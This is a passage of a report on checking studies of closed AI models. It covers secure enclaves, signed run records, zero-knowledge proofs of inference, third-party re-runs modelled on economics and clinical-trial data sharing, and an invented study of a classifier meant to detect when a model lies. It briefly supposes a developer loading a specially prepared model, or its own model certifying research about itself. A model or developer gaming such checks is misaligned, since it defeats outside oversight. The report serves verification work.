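The total slowdown is larger than the percentages suggest. The fastest unprotected run takes 0.445 seconds, while the protected run with activations takes 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of the increase comes from giving up recorded operations, which would slow the work down outside an enclave too. The invented team could accept this, since a job that normally takes an hour would take about five. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording the operations for every layer except the ones under study.

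No developer with weights to protect took part in this test, and the account of it comes from the company selling the service. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the enclave technology as ready for use but the layer for reading a model's internals as still needing to be built and tested. Pour Demain's run is an early test of such a layer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly describes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

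### Signed records from an independent service

A cheaper approach needs no special hardware. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, May 2026) proposes that authors submit a signed record showing that a particular run produced the numbers in their paper. "Nonrepudiable" means that the authors can't later alter or deny what the run produced. Conferences already ask volunteers to test authors' code, but those tests show that the code can produce results, not that it produced the published ones.

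Keita and Homan's tool, K-Veritas, starts the researcher's program and monitors it from outside. It saves what the program prints, hashes the source files before and after the run, and samples processor and memory use every second. At the end, it reduces the whole record to one hash and sends that hash, but not the data or results, to an independent service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. If someone later changes the published accuracy from 88% to 90%, the signature no longer matches the record.

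One public record of training a small language model with 15 million parameters lists a single run of 2 hours and 23 minutes, a final error on unseen text of 1.1907, and 7,200 samples of the machine's activity. At one sample per second, the samples cover only two hours, and the fields that Keita and Homan print don't explain the missing 23 minutes. A results table would not have revealed this gap, which may have a simple cause, such as a limit on stored samples.

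The tool also reports how many runs the researcher started and how many failed, although it can't count runs made without it. Its main weakness is that the researcher controls the computer. Someone who alters the operating system can give the tool false readings, and the service can't detect this because it receives only a hash. Keita and Homan accept this, but argue that researchers can currently fabricate a result with a text editor, whereas with signed records they would have to do real computing or tamper with the operating system. They want to add hardware attestation later.

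In a restricted environment, the custodian controls the computer. A signed record would therefore stop the hypothetical team from changing its 90% figure after the visit, but it would do little to stop the developer from loading another model. Signed records are useful there alongside attestation, but they are a poor substitute for it.

Keita and Homan expect companies to object that the records reveal too much about their systems, so they propose a minimal version with only the final results, times, software versions and random seeds. That version would leave out the hash of the weights, the item a peer of the invented study needs most. They also take seriously the objection that a single signing service would have too much power over what counts as legitimate science. They propose using several independent services and letting conferences accept papers without a record at first, and they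 expect the move to a requirement to take three to eight years.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check, without seeing the secret inputs, that someone carried out a calculation correctly. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to benchmark scores. A developer would publish the score, a hash of the model's weights and a proof that those weights achieve the score on the stated test items. If a customer later doubts which model produced an answer, the developer can prove that it came from weights with the same hash.

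The developer rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations between whole numbers. It then proves that it knows weights and intermediate values for every step that satisfy all the equations, and that the weights match the published hash. Language models mostly multiply and add long lists of numbers, and a method called sumcheck makes such sums quick to verify. It checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. The verifier sends a random challenge in each round, so a developer that cheats will almost certainly be caught.

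Unlike attestation, a cryptographic proof requires no trust in a chip manufacturer, but producing one takes a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI processors are fast because they use 8- or 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the model.

South and colleagues could produce proofs only for small models, such as image classifiers and a model of about GPT-2's design. By 2026, a system called zkLLM could prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper proposes a scheme that takes milliseconds, but the scheme rests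 on weaker assumptions and reveals some of the weights, which a custodian is unlikely to accept.

*Sable* (2026) reports the largest recent speed-up for a complete proof. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. Part of the difference comes from a faster processor. *Sable* also doesn't yet hide the weights, which matters more for a closed model.

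The invented study has 2,000 answers of 100 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens. At zkLLM's rate, proving them for a 13-billion-parameter model would take

200,000 × 13 billion × 30.2 picoseconds ≈ 78,500 seconds, or 22 hours

The same sum gives rough times for other models.

| Proving rate | Size of the model | Time for 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 22 hours |
| *Sable* | 32 billion parameters | 51 to 80 minutes |
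| zkLLM | 1 trillion parameters | 70 days |
| *Sable* | 1 trillion parameters | 27 to 42 hours |

The last two rows are extrapolations. All four figures are probably too low for such short answers, because part of the proving time is the same regardless of text length. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving eight times as many tokens took about 1.8 times as long, and proving 16 tokens with the largest GPT-2 model took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor.

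Other projects reduce the computation by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests whether published weights reach a claimed result on inputs that an auditor chooses, which is close to what a certifier would want. It estimates 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, but that figure is a sum from separate tests of individual operations on made-up data, and it leaves some operations out. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random sample of a model's layers and has been run on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only once.

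In April 2026, Bicakci called these proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Sable* suggests that this is too pessimistic for proofs that don't hide the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the technology as early-stage infrastructure, which is probably still accurate for large closed models.

Proofs that take less computation would still leave some doubt about the model. The provers that Xia and colleagues tested first convert the model's numbers to a simpler format, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the one in use, and a few borderline verdicts could change. The verifier also needs to know which model the hash belongs to. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the verifier compares the hash with the model's "announced" identity, which comes from the developer.

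### What a peer should ask to see

For the hypothetical study, a peer should be able to trace the published 90% back to the weights. The work consists of three jobs, and each needs a signed record with hashes of its inputs and outputs.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Weights, serving software, 2,000 items | Answers and activations |
| Train and score the classifiers | Activations, labels, code for the 40 settings | 40 scores and a verdict on each item |
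| Make the summary table | The scores | The published table |

The peer hashes the published table and looks for that hash in the record of the third job. The third job's input scores should have the same hash as the second job's output scores, and the second job's input activations should have the same hash as the first job's output activations. If the activation hashes differ, someone may have edited or replaced the file between the first two jobs, even though each job ran the approved code.

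The peer should also ask for:

- the full attestation report for each job, with the manufacturer's certificates, and not just a statement that verification succeeded
- the expected measurements, the source code behind them, and a list of any layers that outsiders could not inspect or rebuild
- the hash of the weights, with proof that the developer published it before the visit
- the developer's statement of which public product used those weights, and when
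- the name of whoever verified the reports, which should not be the developer alone.

The nonce has to be arranged in advance, because a peer who reads the paper a year later can't send one to a finished run. A journal or certifier has to send it during the visit and keep a copy. If nobody independent did so, the peer should look in the signed record for a timestamp from an outside service.

If the developer can't provide any of this, the team can still publish, but its paper should state that the developer's word is the only evidence of which model produced the activations.

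## Re-running a study through the same custodian

Once the hypothetical team has left a complete package and the developer has kept the snapshot, a certifier can repeat the study inside the environment. Economists routinely do this because many of them work with payroll, customs or prison records that they are not allowed to remove.

### How France certifies research on confidential data

CASD is a French data centre where researchers can analyse confidential records from the national statistics institute, the central bank and several ministries. In 2019, Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded cascad, a non-profit agency that re-runs other people's studies and issues certificates. The two organisations work together, and CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes the procedure:

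1. The author sends cascad the code, the paper and a readme file that lists the datasets, the software and the versions of its libraries. If the variables have different names in the paper and the code, the author adds a glossary.
2. The authority responsible for the data, usually France's committee on statistical confidentiality, authorises the certification.
3. CASD sets up a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files and software) that holds the code and the confidential data. The certifier can use it only during the certification.
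4. An accredited cascad employee runs the code and checks the results in the tables and figures.
5. cascad sends the author a certificate. The code and paper go into a public archive unless the parties agree otherwise.

The process should take four weeks at most. cascad charges €500. CASD pays for the environment the first time a project asks for a certificate and charges €2,000 for each later one.

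The certifier works in a separate environment from the author. CASD gives security as the reason, but the separation also makes the test stricter. A program may run on the author's machine only because an old library or a half-processed file is still there. On a fresh machine it stops with an error, and the author learns that the package is incomplete.

The conference paper *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* explains that the certifier works on a copy of the same raw data and highlights every discrepancy between the original and reproduced tables. CASD then seals and archives the environment so that it can be consulted if anyone later disputes the certificate. Pérignon (2024) says in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* that the comparison covers every number in the tables and the position and shape of every curve in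 the figures.

CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot. That is few for a centre with several hundred approved projects, and the figure does not include a pass rate. The scheme's main achievement is solving the access problem once for everyone. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles based on CASD data, published in 91 journals. Without cascad, each journal would have needed its own accreditation to check its articles.

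### The American Economic Association's rules

Vilhuber's team tests replication packages for the American Economic Association (AEA) before its journals publish a paper. The team has handled about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, according to the AEA Data Editor, and now deals with about 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training. A certifier for the invented study would need rarer skills, because few people have run a very large model and recorded its activations.

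If Vilhuber's team can't get the data, it may ask an outsider who can. AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* calls this person a third-party replicator, although the job is a reproduction. The outsider must have had no part in the project and must disclose any conflicts of interest. They download the code from a location the data editor provides, never from the author, and rely only on the written instructions. They also consider whether a stranger could find and access the data by following those instructions. They then send the data editor a written report, which lists any contact with the author.

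The ban on informal help matters because an author could get a broken package through the re-run with one phone call, and the next person to try would get stuck at the same step. Labor Dynamics Institute's *External reproducibility checks*, the instructions for these outsiders, therefore asks them to log every run and keep a journal of each problem and its solution. In one example, a program displayed its figures on screen but didn't save them, so the replicator added commands to save them, ran everything again and noted the change. The outsider deletes the data and code only when the editor has no more questions.

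The AEA also requires that access to the data and code be "nonexclusive to the authors". Authors don't have to publish confidential data, but the February 2026 version of the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires them to keep it for at least five years after publication and explain how an independent researcher can get it, including the likely cost and waiting time. The AEA generally doesn't accept an offer to share data "upon request" if the authors decide which requests to grant. A developer makes the same kind of offer when it publishes research on its own closed model and decides who may check it.

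Outside certifiers do only a small part of this work. Vilhuber (2023), in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, reports that his team checked 415 manuscripts between December 2020 and December 2021 and sent 11 of them to third parties, not always because the data were confidential. The team also signed non-disclosure or data-use agreements for 48 manuscripts in 2021, so the journal's staff often accessed the restricted data themselves.

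Even an experienced team with a well-known employer often can't get access to restricted data. Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, reports that 62% of the 384 papers the AEA assessed in 2025 used data with access restrictions, and that his team obtained private access for 45% of those. That is about 107 papers with access and 131 without. The obstacles can be mundane. For a study of Swedish prison records, the authors had arranged remote access for Vilhuber, but he had to be in Europe to use it, and the Omicron wave of COVID-19 prevented his trip.

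### The threat of entry

In economics, a threat of entry is the possibility that a new competitor will join a market, which can restrain a company even if no competitor ever arrives. Vilhuber applies the idea to research. An author who publishes a wrong number may be found out if somebody else can get the same data and code, and so has a reason to check it first, but that reason is gone if nobody else can ever get the data. Vilhuber doesn't know how many people need this access for the threat to work. He hypothesizes that one independent and unbiased researcher is enough, but he doesn't test it.

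The invented team faces this threat if a journal can send in a certifier. The developer faces it only if it can't choose or refuse the certifier. A developer with a veto could admit certifiers for studies it expects to fail and refuse them for studies that flatter it, which would leave the flattering ones the least tested.

Access can also end after publication. Zillow, an American property company, used to give academics free access to ZTRAX, its property records database. Any university researcher could apply, and Zillow reviewed applications every quarter. It stopped accepting applications on 1 July 2021. Researchers with contracts could continue their approved projects, but newcomers can no longer get the data to check papers that dozens of people could have verified when the papers were published.

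The outcome was different when the US Energy Information Administration paused access to some of its data around 2016. Researchers who already held the data kept it, and they have since published detailed disagreements about how to analyse it. A certifier who gets a copy early can keep a dispute going after access stops, but a developer is unlikely to let anyone keep a copy of a model. The invented study's certifier should therefore enter the environment before the paper is published, while the snapshot and the people who know how to run it are still available.

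### How often re-runs succeed

According to Pérignon, earlier studies in economics and finance reproduced between 14% and 52% of results. The failures were mostly due to bugs and missing code, data or information. In one project, 168 teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad re-ran their code on the same raw data, it got exactly the same results 52% of the time.

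A larger study, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher rate. Its teams re-ran the analyses from 110 articles in 12 leading journals and reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. The other cases had incomplete code or data, code that didn't run, or inconsistent results. The teams fixed wrong file paths and missing software packages rather than counting them as failures.

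Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues warn that 85% may be an upper limit. All 12 journals require authors to share their materials, and most employ a data editor who tests packages before publication. The sample also over-represents studies with public data. With confidential files and, so far, no data editor, the invented study could easily fail its first re-run for reasons other than deception, so a certifier should plan for two attempts.

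Evidence on restricted data is only starting to appear. Fitzgerald, Fiala and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of research conducted with administrative data*, cite a sample of 158 articles from the top five economics journals, of which 48% needed restricted data for some of their main findings. They planned a three-day event in February 2026 for teams to re-run six papers based on confidential records from Statistics Netherlands. All six papers had public code and came from journals with strict transparency rules. The July 2026 abstract describes the plan but gives no results. Even if all six re-runs succeeded, a lot of uncertainty would remain, because a true success rate of 70% would produce that result about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

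### Whether AI can make certification cheaper

Pérignon cites an estimate that 12 leading economics journals pay an average of $763 to check a paper using separate teams and would pay $330 if they shared one. He runs an agency that would gain from sharing, but the saving is plausible because the journals would no longer duplicate computers and software. He adds that rebuilding the author's computing environment takes longer than any other step except getting access. A container image in the replication package saves much of that work.

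AI could save more if it can do the certifier's job. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested this in a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers had already reproduced those results, so every team's task was possible.

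Some teams worked without AI, and some used ChatGPT as they liked. The "AI-led" teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT. They weren't allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves, although they could run the code that ChatGPT wrote and adjust file paths.

| Type of team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1.70 | 1.00 |
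| AI-assisted | 32 of 35 (91%) | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 13 of 35 (37%) | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the trial ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound. The comparison between the other two groups may be more useful. Teams with ChatGPT reproduced results about as often as teams without it, but found fewer than half as many major errors. Reproducing a published number and finding errors in the code are separate skills, so a certifier could automate the re-run and still pay a person to read the code.

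In a restricted environment, the certifier also can't paste the team's confidential prompts into an outside chatbot, so any AI assistant would have to run inside the environment. If the developer supplied its own model for this, that model would be helping to certify research about itself, so an open-weight model would be a better choice.

### Who certifies a closed-model study and who pays

The French and American rules need some changes to work for a closed model, mainly because the model's custodian has an interest in the result. CASD doesn't gain or lose if a paper on French wages turns out to be wrong, but the developer in the invented study may want people to believe that a simple classifier can detect when its model is lying.

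The journal, not the developer or the team, should therefore choose the certifier. It could choose a non-profit agency like cascad, a government AI institute or its own data editor. The developer could vet several candidates for security in advance and let the journal pick among them. It should agree to this when it admits the team, before anyone knows the results. An agreement that covers several years and many studies would reduce repeated vetting and protect a certifier from losing access soon after it reports a mismatch.

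A cheaper option is to have the custodian's own staff re-run the study. Labor Dynamics Institute's *Reproducibility and confidential or proprietary data*, the outline of a conference session, raises the idea of a network of "insiders" who run the code. In Vilhuber's example, an employee of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics re-ran a study of the bureau's restricted survey data and confirmed the results. Vilhuber's own team had also checked the study. A developer's engineer could do a useful trial run of the invented team's package, but readers would have little reason to treat that as an independent check.

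Vilhuber also proposes a way to avoid many re-runs. Under his TRACE framework, the organisation that runs the computer records which files went in, what the software did and which files came out, and signs the record. A journal that trusts the organisation can then accept the original run. Vilhuber argues that restricted data centres are suited to this because they have no stake in any particular paper. The developer of a closed model does have a stake, so its signed record is better used to help a certifier than to replace one. The record would be valuable if the developer has since withdrawn the model, a case Vilhuber mentions for commercial language models.

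Pérignon suggests that authors pay for checks they request voluntarily, and that journals and research funders share the cost of compulsory ones. For the invented study, the developer could provide the processors, since nobody else can. The journal or a funder should pay the certifier's fee. If the team has to pay it, as authors do at cascad, the fee should be fixed in advance and be the same whether the study passes or fails.

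### What the certifier runs and reports

The certifier starts from the public part of the package and asks the developer to load the snapshot and the stored files into a new environment. The certifier compares the hashes with the published ones before running anything.

A case from Vilhuber's work shows what can happen without this step. A study of French exporters used customs records obtained directly from the customs agency. By the time cascad re-ran the study, the same records were available through CASD, but the two extracts differed slightly. The check became a replication and robustness exercise, and the differences went into the paper's appendix. Likewise, if the weights in the invented study have a new hash, the certifier should report that the re-run studied a different model, even if the result is still close to 90%.

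If the hashes match, the certifier runs all 40 settings and compares each score and each of the 2,000 verdicts with the originals. The tolerance for differences should be based on the flip rate the team measured before it left. The certifier should also fix the number of runs in advance and report every one, because repeating a noisy run often enough will eventually produce 1,800 by chance.

Vilhuber complains that existing certificates omit basic information: whether the authors influenced the work, whether the computer had internet access, whether a database had changed since the original study, and whether the certifiers altered the code. A one-page report on the invented study could include all of this.

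| Part of the report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Certifier | Name, employer and conflicts of interest; chosen by the journal |
| Snapshot | Hashes of weights and serving software match those published by the team |
| Environment | New machine built from the package, no internet access |
| Contact with the team | One question about a missing file, sent through the editor |
| Changes to the code | Two file paths corrected |
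| Main result | 1,796 of 2,000 correct, against 1,800 in the paper |
| Verdicts that differ | 94, of which 49 went from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right |
| Other settings | All 40 scores, with the differences from the originals |
| Not tested | Whether the items measure deception |

The developer has to review this report before the report leaves the environment, as it did with the team's table. The agreement should let the developer remove confidential details but not the verdict, set a deadline for the review, and require the report to mark each deletion. Otherwise the developer could hold back a mismatch by never finishing the review.

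### What happens on a mismatch

Suppose the certifier gets 1,768, which is too far from 1,800 to be due to chance at a 5% flip rate. The certifier can use the stored files from each stage of the study to help find where the difference arose.

| What the certifier re-runs | Items right |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the stored activations | 1,800 |
| Classifier on new activations from the stored answers | 1,799 |
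| Whole study, with new answers from the model | 1,768 |

The score falls only when the model writes new answers, so the classifier's code and the recording of activations are probably fine. The certifier should look at what affects the answers, such as the system prompt, a date inserted into it, or a filter that the developer has added since. If the first row had come out at 1,768, the most likely causes would be a changed library or a random step in training the classifier.

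The certifier reports the mismatch to the journal's editor, who asks the team or the developer for an explanation. If the package is at fault, the team repairs it and the certifier tries again. Repeat attempts are normal in economics, where Vilhuber's group writes about 1.6 reports per manuscript and most papers need no more than two rounds. If the published number is wrong, the team corrects the paper. If the developer has changed something in the environment, it restores the original or says that it can't.

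Pérignon argues that the editor, not the certifier, should decide whether a paper passes, because the certifier may not know the standards of the field. cascad promises its best efforts but accepts no liability if a certified paper later proves irreproducible. If a gap of 1.6 points remains unexplained, an editor might reasonably publish the paper with both numbers. The journal should also publish failed reports, because readers who see only certificates can't tell whether a team passed on its first try or went to three certifiers before one said yes.

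### Errors that a re-run repeats

Suppose instead that everything matches. The certifier used the same custodian, snapshot, code and test items as the team, so any fault in these would affect both runs equally.

A model that the developer had specially prepared for the study would pass the re-run, because the developer would load the same file for the certifier. The re-run rules out a swap between the original study and the re-run, but not one made before the study.

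Mistakes in the code also come back. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 test items were accidentally among the items used to train the classifier. The classifier has in effect memorised them and gets all 400 right, along with 1,400 of the other 1,600. The total is 1,800, or 90%, in every re-run, but the accuracy on items it hasn't seen is

1,400 / 1,600 = 87.5%

A certifier who only follows the instructions would pass this study and miss the overlap between the training and test files, which comparing them would reveal in seconds.

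The labels can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, the score was 90% when answers were labeled by the instruction and 78% when they were labeled by whether they were true. The re-run reproduces the 90% because the plan specifies labeling by the instruction. The certifier can calculate the 78% from the stored verdicts without using the model, as long as the package records which answers were true.

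While inside, the certifier could also try 500 new questions, which takes a quarter of the computing time of the original test. If the true accuracy is 90%, the difference between the new score and the old one has a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

A drop of more than three points would therefore be a warning. The overlap described above would cause a drop of only 2.5 points, which a sample this small could easily miss, so testing on new questions can't replace reading the code. New questions would, however, catch a classifier that works only on the team's own style of question. The team and the developer have to allow for new questions in the original access agreement, because a certifier admitted only to repeat the listed jobs can't add another one.

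## What clinical trial data platforms show about checking restricted research

Since about 2013, drug companies have let outsiders analyse confidential patient data from clinical trials through shared platforms. The companies ran the trials and sell the medicines, so they have a stake in what outsiders find. That makes them a closer parallel to an AI developer than a national statistics office is. The platforms publish figures on who asks for data and what happens to the requests, so we can see whether access leads to checking.

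### Why companies opened their data

Part of the reason was ethical. In 2016 an international committee of medical journal editors called data sharing an obligation to trial participants, who had put themselves at risk. The committee proposed that researchers publish anonymised patient records within six months of their results. After much debate, it settled in 2017 for a plan in each paper stating whether and how the authors would share their data (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018, *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*).

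Companies also had reputations to protect. Medtronic, a medical device maker, agreed to release its data on a bone-growth product in 2011, after a public dispute about side effects, including cancer. In 2013 the American and European drug industry associations promised to share trial data "responsibly", which they took to include preserving the incentive to invest in research. The promise is still voluntary. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* notes that neither US nor EU rules oblige companies to share patient-level data.

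Companies had reasons to worry about who would request their trial data. The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015) lists lawyers preparing lawsuits, competitors and consultants to investors among the potential recipients. The three main platforms therefore review each request before releasing any data.

### How the platforms work

The Yale University Open Data Access project (YODA) began in 2011 with Medtronic and has shared Johnson & Johnson's trials since 2014. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) brought several drug companies together on one site in January 2014. Vivli is a non-profit platform. Its *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) describes it as a "neutral broker" between those who hold data and those who want it.

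A request follows roughly the same path on each platform. The researcher picks trials from a public list and submits a proposal. The company checks that it can supply the data, and reviewers judge whether the research has scientific merit. If they approve, the researcher's institution signs an agreement and the researcher usually analyses the data in a secure online workspace. Vivli also allows downloads with permission, according to its *Data Request Overview*.

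The proposal should include an analysis plan. *Best practice for analysis of shared clinical trial data* recommends one because re-analysts, like anyone who returns to finished data, can mislead themselves by trying many analyses. This can lead them to wrongly reject a finding as well as wrongly confirm one. For example, someone who wanted to overturn the invented team's 90% could try different labelling rules until one gave 78%.

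Researchers also have to report what they found. CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* calls for a journal article within a year of finishing the analysis. If that isn't possible, CSDR's *Access to Data* calls for a public summary of what the researchers did and why they stopped. YODA posts a summary of results for every project, including those the researchers didn't complete.

### Who can refuse a request

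The platforms differ most in how much power they leave to the company. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), most of whom work for YODA or for the companies whose data it shares, describe YODA's rules in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. YODA has the final say on every request, and its reviewers don't know who is asking or who is paying for the research. The company, which doesn't know the applicant's name either, checks whether it has the data and can prepare them, and whether it has already done or started a similar analysis. YODA then publishes both reviews.

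On CSDR, the company reviews the proposal before the independent panel does. According to CSDR's *Review of Requests*, some companies may, in exceptional cases, reject a proposal because of a conflict of interest or a "competitive risk", though CSDR publishes the reason. On Vivli, the company that contributed the data decides whether to use the independent panel, according to Vivli's *News & Events*. Law, Couturier and colleagues (2023) state in *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's "Consultation on proposals for legislative changes for clinical trials"* that the company behind the data can deny a request on either platform.

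| | YODA | CSDR | Vivli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company checks | Whether the data exist, whether it can prepare them, and whether it has done or started similar work | Whether the request meets its requirements; for some companies, competitive risk | Whether it can fulfil the request |
| Who judges the science | YODA's reviewers, who don't know the applicant | An independent panel run by Wellcome, a British charity | An independent panel, or another body the company chooses |
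| Can the company refuse? | No, but it can report that the data are unavailable | Yes | Yes |
| Requests | 100 for Johnson & Johnson data by August 2018 | 757 by April 2024 | 2,233 by October 2026 |
| Approved | 90 | 484 | 1,054 |
| Turned down | None | 91 by the panel, including some told to resubmit | 281 |

Companies seem to rarely veto proposals openly. In CSDR's *Metrics* (2024), only two of 757 proposals failed because of a conflict of interest or competitive risk. Far more requests end because researchers withdraw them. On Vivli, researchers withdrew 865 requests, three times as many as reviewers denied (Vivli, 2026).

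Companies have more influence over which trials are listed. By September 2022, researchers had asked CSDR's companies about roughly 1,790 unlisted trials, and the companies had said no to 1,034 (58%). At YODA, 83 of the 207 trials that researchers asked about were unavailable. The reasons were often reasonable, such as the trial still running or having only just ended, but in 11 cases a partner company had not agreed to share. According to *A 10-year update*, about half of the patient-level data on newly approved medicines is closed to requests.

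An AI developer could do the same without refusing any application. Suppose the developer in the invented study lets an independent panel decide on every request, but offers only the snapshot its customers use. No one could then compare that snapshot with an earlier version that had no safety training, yet the panel's record would still show a 100% approval rate. An approval rate therefore needs to come with a list of the snapshots that exist and the reason any of them are not offered.

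### How long access takes and what it costs

CSDR gives full timings for only four of the proposals it received in 2021. These took a median of five months from submission to access. For the 2021 proposals in general, company checks took an average of two months, panel review one month, signing the agreement 1.4 months, and preparing the data less than a month. Most of the wait was for reviews and signatures, as in the tests of secure enclaves.

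Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) waited longer for the data they requested for *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*. They dealt with many companies, some of which sent them to a platform. The median time from request to data was 253 days, partly because of legal review on their own side. If a peer of the invented study applied on 1 December and waited that long, the visit would start around 11 August, and the developer may have stopped keeping the snapshot by then.

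YODA and CSDR don't charge researchers. The companies pay instead, but Ross and colleagues doubt this can last once smaller firms and universities start to share data from their own trials. Even with free access, users of the workspace for Johnson & Johnson data found it hard to learn, could not always add data from elsewhere, and sometimes lost work when programs closed. Of 82 projects that got access, researchers abandoned 19 because they had no time or lacked the statistical skill to work in the platform. A certifier who has to record activations from a very large model would need even more time and skill.

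### Two teams and one bone-growth product

YODA's first project was a planned double check of the evidence on rhBMP-2, a Medtronic protein that surgeons use to make vertebrae grow together. Medtronic gave YODA the patient-level data from 17 trials with 2,091 participants, 1,077 of whom had received it. YODA invited applications and picked two teams of specialists in reviewing medical evidence, one at the University of York and one at Oregon Health & Science University.

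*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes how two teams reviewed the same trial data with the same research aims, time and funding. Each team wrote its own protocol and registered a short version, and neither knew the other's methods or results until after publication. The teams sent their questions to a YODA coordinator, so they had no direct contact with Medtronic. Separate groups of reviewers read the two draft reports, though a Medtronic representative took part in the review. The teams received the data in December 2011, and their papers came out in June 2013.

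The York team chose to combine trials of all types of spinal surgery, while the Oregon team analysed each type separately and had enough data for two. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with rhBMP-2, and brackets show the 95% confidence interval.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrae fused after 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) and 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
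| Cancer within 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer within 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York concluded that the product makes fusion more likely and Oregon found no consistent difference, but their estimates hardly conflict. One of Oregon's two estimates, 1.16, is higher than York's 1.14. It isn't statistically significant because it is based on 637 patients, compared with York's 1,078, so its confidence interval is wider and includes 1.

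The cancer results differ mainly because Oregon reported results at 24 months and York did not. After 48 months, neither team found a significant increase. Oregon advised caution about its 24-month result because the absolute risk was low and the cancers varied in type. The teams reached similar conclusions about the treatment's benefit. York judged the reduction in pain too small to matter to patients, and Oregon saw no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft.

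Low and colleagues include YODA's founders and a member of each team, so they are partly describing their own work. The two-team design is still the best one here for checking an important study of a closed model. A single certifier who re-ran York's code would have got 1.14 and reported a match, but the second team showed how much the conclusion depended on pooling the operations. In the invented study, one team might pool all deceptive answers while another separates simple factual lies from evasive answers. If the classifier worked on only one kind, the second team's analysis would show that.

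### How often re-analyses agree

Larger projects have since tried to measure how often reanalysis reproduces a trial's results. Naudet and colleagues selected all 37 eligible trials from *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which require authors to share data, and obtained usable data for 17. One researcher repeated each main analysis as the paper described it, and a statistician helped examine any discrepancy.

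The researchers fully reproduced 14 of the 17 papers. Two more contained errors but led to similar conclusions, and one didn't describe its methods well enough to repeat. At first the researchers planned to count any difference above 2% as a failure, but they dropped the rule after a few trials because a difference of that size may or may not matter to a patient.

Most of the datasets were already cleaned and ready to analyse, so mistakes the original researchers made earlier, for instance when turning patients' forms into a table, could go unnoticed. The equivalent in the invented study is a re-run that starts from the stored activations without querying the model.

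Siebert and colleagues used a stricter method. They randomly selected 62 of 292 main trials behind medicines that the European Commission had approved. One researcher collected each trial's patient data and protocol in a dossier. A second worked out an analysis from the protocol and recorded it publicly, without having seen the published results, the original code or the statistical analysis plan. Two others compared the new result with the published one. If the conclusions had differed, the second researcher would have looked at the original analysis plan for an explanation, and a senior statistician would have done a third analysis if the difference remained.

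Siebert and colleagues received data for only 10 of the 62 trials, and they reproduced the conclusions of all 10. They count the other 52 as not reproducible, because outsiders cannot reproduce them without the data, and report a rate of 16%. Counting only the trials with data would give 100%, which is also correct. If a developer gave certifiers access to 10 of 62 studies and the results of all 10 matched, readers would likewise need both rates.

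Ten successes out of ten are also possible with a fairly high failure rate. If the true success rate were 74%, that result would occur about 5% of the time. The companies that shared their data may have been those with the least reason to worry about a check.

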